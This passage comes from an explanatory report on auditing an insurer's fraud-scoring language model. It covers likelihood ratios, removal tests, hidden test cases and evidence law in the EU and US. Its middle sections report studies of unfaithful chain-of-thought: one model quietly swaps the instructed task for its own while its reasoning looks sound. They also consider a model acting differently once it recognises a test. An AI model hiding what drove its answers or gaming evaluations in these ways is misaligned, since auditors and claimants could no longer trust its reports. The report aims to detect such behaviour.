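| Raised cover | 50 | 50 |
| Date of the photo | 10 | 40 |
| No forced entry | 50 | 45 |
| Neighbour's report | 200 | 190 |
| Claimant's address | 100 | 25 |

Removing the new policy should lower the total to 60, not 20, because the raised cover then regains its LR of 6. The auditor has to work out each expected total from how the clues in the record depend on each other, instead of dividing by the removed clue's LR.

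Two rows are wrong. Removing the photo's date should have cut the total tenfold, but cut it only 2.5-fold. Removing the address, which isn't in the record, cut it fourfold. Since 2.5 × 4 = 10, the model seems to have attributed to the photo an effect that came partly from the claimant's address. If the runs vary as much as in the earlier example of a user's belief, chance could produce differences of up to about 1.3-fold, enough to explain the other four rows but not these two.

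The address appears in the table only because the auditor thought to remove it. An audit should therefore also remove items that ought to have no effect, such as names, addresses and occupations.

Two overlapping clues can hide each other's influence when only one is removed at a time. Removing the new policy changes the expected total by a factor of 1.7 and removing the raised cover changes it by a factor of 2, but removing both changes it by a factor of 10. The auditor should remove such clues together as well as separately.

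A missing item can also look suspicious in itself. If every claimant must send a photo, the model may treat a missing photo as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Reversing the clue avoids this. A photo dated before the burglary appears in 80% of staged claims and 98% of honest ones, an LR of 0.82, so the total should fall to about 8.

*Position* (2026) describes a related check on a model's written reasoning. Researchers take the factors that the reasoning lists as decisive, write new prompts in which those factors differ, and test whether the model's answers change as the reasoning implies. A likelihood ratio makes the check stricter because it predicts the size of the change as well as its direction.

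### Hiding known cases in live work

The auditor needs cases with known answers to check whether the recorded LRs are right. The insurer can copy closed claims, replace the names and dates, and feed the copies into the model's daily work without marking them. Someone outside the claims team keeps a list of the copies so no handler acts on one by mistake.

Suppose the insurer does this with 200 staged claims, which ended in confessions, and 600 honest ones, where police caught the burglar. A recalculated total of 100 or more counts as a flag. The model flags 50 of the staged claims (25%) and 3 of the honest ones (0.5%), so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 25/0.5 = 50. The totals of 100 or more are therefore at least twice as high as they should be.

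Even 50 may be too high. People who confess may have staged their burglaries clumsily, and a claim is unusually easy to recognise as honest when the burglar left enough traces for police to make an arrest. Both kinds of selection make the model look better than it is. The insurer could instead fully investigate a random sample of live claims, whether or not the model flagged them. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 990 honest claims but only about 10 staged ones, so it would give a fair estimate of how often the model flags honest claims but a very rough estimate of how often it catches fraud.

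### Capping the reported strength

A count of only three false flags in 600 could easily be luck. By the method used earlier for sample sizes, the true rate could be as high as 1.3%, and dividing 25% by 1.3% gives an LR of about 19. The insurer should therefore report an LR of no more than 19 for a flagged claim, even if the LRs of the individual clues multiply to 5,000. Allowing for sampling error in the 25% would lower the cap a little further.

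For the stolen watch, the cap reduces the probability that the claimant staged the burglary from 50% to 16%.

### Leaving the prior to the decision-maker

The model reports the capped LR and stops there. A named claims manager supplies the prior odds and decides what to do.

The prior matters a great deal when fraud is rare. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 burglary claims a year and 1,000 of them are staged. At the rates in the hidden test, the model would flag 250 staged claims and 495 honest ones. About two-thirds of the flagged claimants would be honest, even though a flag has an LR of 50 and the model flags only 1 in 200 honest claims.

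A special unit receives only suspicious claims, of which 1 in 5 is staged. There, the same capped LR of 19 gives an 83% probability of fraud. Using that figure in every unit would badly mislead the managers who handle ordinary claims.

The unit also needs to know why claims were referred to it. If staff refer claims because of a new policy and raised cover, the unit's prior already reflects those two clues. The other three clues have a combined LR of 10, which gives a probability of 71%. Using the recorded combined LR of 100 would count the referral clues twice and give 96%.

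The manager also has to decide how much certainty each action needs. If an investigation costs $400 and catching a staged claim saves $8,000, investigating pays for itself at any probability above 5%, so a probability of 16% is enough to justify asking a few questions about the watch. It is far too low to justify refusing the claim or calling the police.

### Whether written reasoning shows what moved the model

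Reading a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, may not be an adequate substitute for the removal tests. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. In an unfaithful case, information also goes directly from the prompt to the answer, as the claimant's address did.

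The paper separates three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if it settles the answer, complete if it contains everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. The fraud record could fail on each of these separately. An auditor can check completeness by comparing the total from a copy of the model that sees only the record with the total from a copy that reads the whole file. Calculating the total in software makes the record necessary and sufficient for the total by design. But the address can influence the LRs the model enters, so the removal tests are still needed.

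Many experiments on faithfulness plant a hint, such as a sentence giving the answer, and count how often a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate below 20% for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. These models are old, and a planted answer is unusual in a prompt, so the rates may not apply when a model reviews an insurance file.

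Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The paper's own experiments changed prompts to test ordinary model behaviour. In some cases, the model's reasoning gave a wrong cause for its behaviour. In others, the reasoning contained nothing false but left out an important part of the decision, an omission that is harder for an auditor to detect.

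A model's reasoning can also look responsible when the model has replaced the task it was given with a different one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to source documents as instructed. One Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65% of its reasoning on opposing sources and 97% on safety and social topics. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning that it had, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81% of cases. A fraud model could similarly write a sensible paragraph about forged documents and disregard a locksmith's letter that the insurer had told it to accept, and an auditor would need the original instruction to notice the substitution.

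*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning that eight models wrote when they reached opposite answers to the same factual question. After the researchers removed stock phrases, these texts were 96% as similar as texts that led to the same answer. Honest explanations of opposite answers could also be very similar, because they would discuss the same facts and might differ only in one decisive sentence. Even so, citing the right clues is weak evidence that those clues determined the answer. In models that produce separate internal reasoning, that reasoning varied more with the decision than the explanation shown to users did, so an insurer should store both if it can.

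Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes similar findings that written reasoning influenced the answer more on problems that took more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. On that basis, the record is more trustworthy for a claim whose five clues the model must combine than for one it can judge with little computation.

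Auditors should run more removal tests on borderline claims than on obvious ones. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), the final answer was less faithful to the reasoning when the model was more uncertain about the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Faithfulness had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct, so a model's accuracy on known cases isn't good evidence that its explanations are faithful.

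### If the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that a case is a test. Old prices, mismatched dates or unusually complete files can reveal that a claim is a copy. To check how easily the copies can be identified, an auditor can ask a claims handler or a second model to sort a mixture of 100 copies and 100 live claims. Guessing would get about 100 right. If the sorter gets 140 right, the copies are too easy to identify and need revising. If the sorter does no better than chance, the tested model may still have detected something that the sorter missed.

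The share of live claims the model flags is another check. If 1% of claims are staged and the model behaves as it did on the hidden cases, it should flag about 0.75% of live claims. If it flags 2% instead, either about 6% of claims are staged or the model treats live claims differently from the hidden cases. Investigating a random sample of the flagged claims would help to show which.

### After a model update

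The cap of 19 applies to one version of the model. When the developer releases another, the insurer can run the 800 known cases again, but the count of false flags is an imprecise measure. At the old version's rate of 0.5%, seven or more false flags in 600 cases would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so seven would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if the new version's true rate were twice as high, the count would reach seven only 39% of the time, and the insurer would usually miss the change.

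Comparing the two versions' totals claim by claim is much more sensitive than counting false flags. If the new version typically doubles the totals for honest claims, the comparison will show it long before enough false flags accumulate. This comparison can show the insurer that the model has changed, but the insurer needs the known outcomes to justify a new cap. It should keep using the old version until it has a new cap.

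### Lund and Iyer's objection

The audit ends with a claims manager multiplying prior odds by an LR that someone else produced. This is the step that Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dispute. They write Bayes' rule with an owner for every term:

recipient's posterior odds = recipient's prior odds × recipient's LR

When a recipient multiplies their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio (LR), it is called "deferential Bayes". An LR is a ratio of someone's probabilities, and the laws of probability don't determine what those should be. Two experts can reason flawlessly from different data and assumptions and still disagree. In an example from NIST, one expert gives an LR of 50 for a blueberry stain having come from a particular pie, and another gives 500. The verdict may depend on which expert the jury hears. Lund concludes that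 "there is no true LR that can be shared".

On this view, the recipient has learned only that an expert reported a certain number. The recipient should ask how probable that report would be under each hypothesis, a method that Peter Morris worked out in the 1970s. The same method applies to a verdict, an LR or an algorithm's output. The weight a report deserves then depends heavily on the expert's record. Lund and Iyer compare an expert who has made no errors in many realistic tests with one who has made several errors in a few. If both make the same statement, the first expert's deserves more weight.

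They also concede a weakness in the purely Bayesian view, which would let a juror give an expert more weight because of an accent or good clothes. They therefore want recipients to reason scientifically as well, and to stay sceptical until they see performance data. The same advice suits people who read a language model's output, since its fluent prose can similarly impress them.

Defenders of the LR have several replies. Some forensic scholars whom Lund and Iyer cite accept that recipients must assign their own weight, while others, including Aitken and Taroni, envision the court adopting the expert's LR. Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science at Lausanne, told NIST that transparency matters more than statistical purity. Champod thinks the jury needs to know the basis of the testimony, where the data come from and why the expert judges them as they do. A good calibration record,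 as noted earlier, also weakens the objection. Lund and Iyer themselves accept LRs where any two people's assessments would differ too little to matter.

If Lund and Iyer are right, a manager should treat a model's "LR 100" as a report to interpret. The insurer should give the manager the counts behind it, which are 50 flags in 200 staged claims and 3 in 600 honest ones. The manager might take the LR of a flag as 50, as 19 to allow for chance, or as less than 19 because confessed frauds are easier to spot than live ones. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the first two values give fraud probabilities of 34% and 16%. On the defenders' position, the insurer can choose the LR once, publish its reasons and have every manager use 19.

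The two sides agree more here than in the courtroom, since both would replace the model's own number with one based on its record. A shared figure would also keep managers from treating similar claimants differently, as they would if each chose their own. But Champod's reply is weaker for a model than for a person, because it relies on experts explaining their judgments, and a model's explanation may leave out the address. Transparency about a model therefore has to come mainly from removal tests and known cases, the kind of data Lund and Iyer ask for.

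### European rules

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight. The insurer's use of its fraud model would not fall under the entry on evidence, but a police force that used the same model to assess the evidence against the claimant would need to consider that entry.

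These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026 through amendments that Parliament approved in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. The rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, an official timeline updated on 21 October 2026. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

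Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Insurers and police forces therefore have little official detail on what counts as adequate testing of an evidence system.

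### The proposed US evidence rule

American federal courts already test expert evidence for reliability under the *Daubert* standard. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists the factors judges consider, including whether the technique is testable, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use. An expert who relies on AI has to meet this test, and lawyers can challenge the AI's role in the work. *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (CBS News, 2026) covers one such case, in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help write a report for a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

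The gap concerns AI output presented without an expert witness. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), notes that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. In the insurance case, a claims clerk could similarly tell a court that the model had flagged the burglary as staged.

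Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have closed this gap by applying the reliability test for experts to "machine-generated" evidence. During public comment, from August 2025 to February 2026, most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in response but recommended no action on it for the time being. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it agreed in June and sent the rule back for more study.

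The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note gives judges several things to consider:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
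- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works.

The fraud audit would supply much of this. The note also suggests that a party that cannot explain its system can make up for this with validation studies that show a low error rate. A judge would have to read such a rate carefully, because the insurer could truthfully testify that its model wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest claims, and the court might not realise that two-thirds of the flags are false. A party that offers a flag as evidence should give the rates at which the model flags staged claims and honest claims, so that the court can work out the LR.

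The rule's future is doubtful. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule might not take effect for years. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years away. Bellin instead proposes treating an AI's statement like one made by an absent person, so that the hearsay rules would decide when a witness could repeat it.

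### State rules

Some states have adopted their own requirements. Utah has had its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence since 6 March 2026, when the legislature approved it by a two-thirds vote in each house (Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026)). In Louisiana, a law in force since August 2025 requires attorneys to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. Garcia (2025), in *AI Meets the Courtroom*, calls it the first inclusive statewide framework for AI-generated evidence. The law mainly targets forgeries, though, and an authentic printout of a fraud flag can still overstate the strength of the evidence.

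A New York bill would go further. According to BillTrack50 (2025), a party would have to prove that the AI was reliable for the specific use, and independent, admissible evidence would have to substantially support the output, so a fraud flag alone would never be enough to prove a case. The bill was in committee in January 2026. Maryland has long had a rule on computer-generated evidence, and EDRM's *Suggested A.I. Rule* (2026) proposes an amendment to cover AI.

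StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that new California laws create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state register of AI auditors. An insurer could hire such an auditor to hold the list of hidden cases, so that the insurer isn't tempted to choose easy ones.

### Canadian trials of a court tool

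A Canadian team is building a free tool to help courts and people without lawyers spot evidence made or altered with AI. The prototype combines several detection methods. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026) relays an interview in which project co-director Maura Grossman said that laboratory results had been encouraging, but that in two real-world attempts the methods disagreed too much to guide a user.

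The tool looks for forgeries and doesn't weigh evidence in general, and two attempts are too few to measure an error rate, but they illustrate how a system can do well in the laboratory and fail in practice. Grossman pointed out that images lose detail and identifying data when people share them online, and that the original may no longer exist by the time a dispute reaches court. A detector validated on clean originals has therefore not been tested on the files that courts receive. The LR of 10 for the photo of the stolen watch has the same weakness, because it assumes that only 2% of honest claimants send a photo with a date after the burglary. If forwarding photos through messaging apps replaces the original date in 10% of both honest and staged claims, the LR falls to about 2.4.
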